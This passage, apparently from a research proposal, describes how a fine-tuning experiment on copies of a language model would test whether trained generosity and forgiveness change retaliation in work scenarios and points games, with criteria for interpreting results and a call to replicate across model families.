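The training experiment could show that generosity and retaliation are not separate in the model tested. This would be the case if copies trained only to give also retaliated much less than copies trained on unrelated text, in both the work scenarios and the points games. The evidence against separation would be stronger if copies trained only to forgive also gave more. The two would also not be separate if training in giving reliably increased retaliation, as strong reciprocity might suggest.

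The results would support separation if giving rose substantially and the 95% range for the change in retaliation excluded all but small effects. A statistically nonsignificant change in retaliation would not be enough by itself. The copies trained to forgive would also have to retaliate less, to show that the tasks can detect such a change. Researchers would need to repeat the experiment in several model families, because one model may not represent others.
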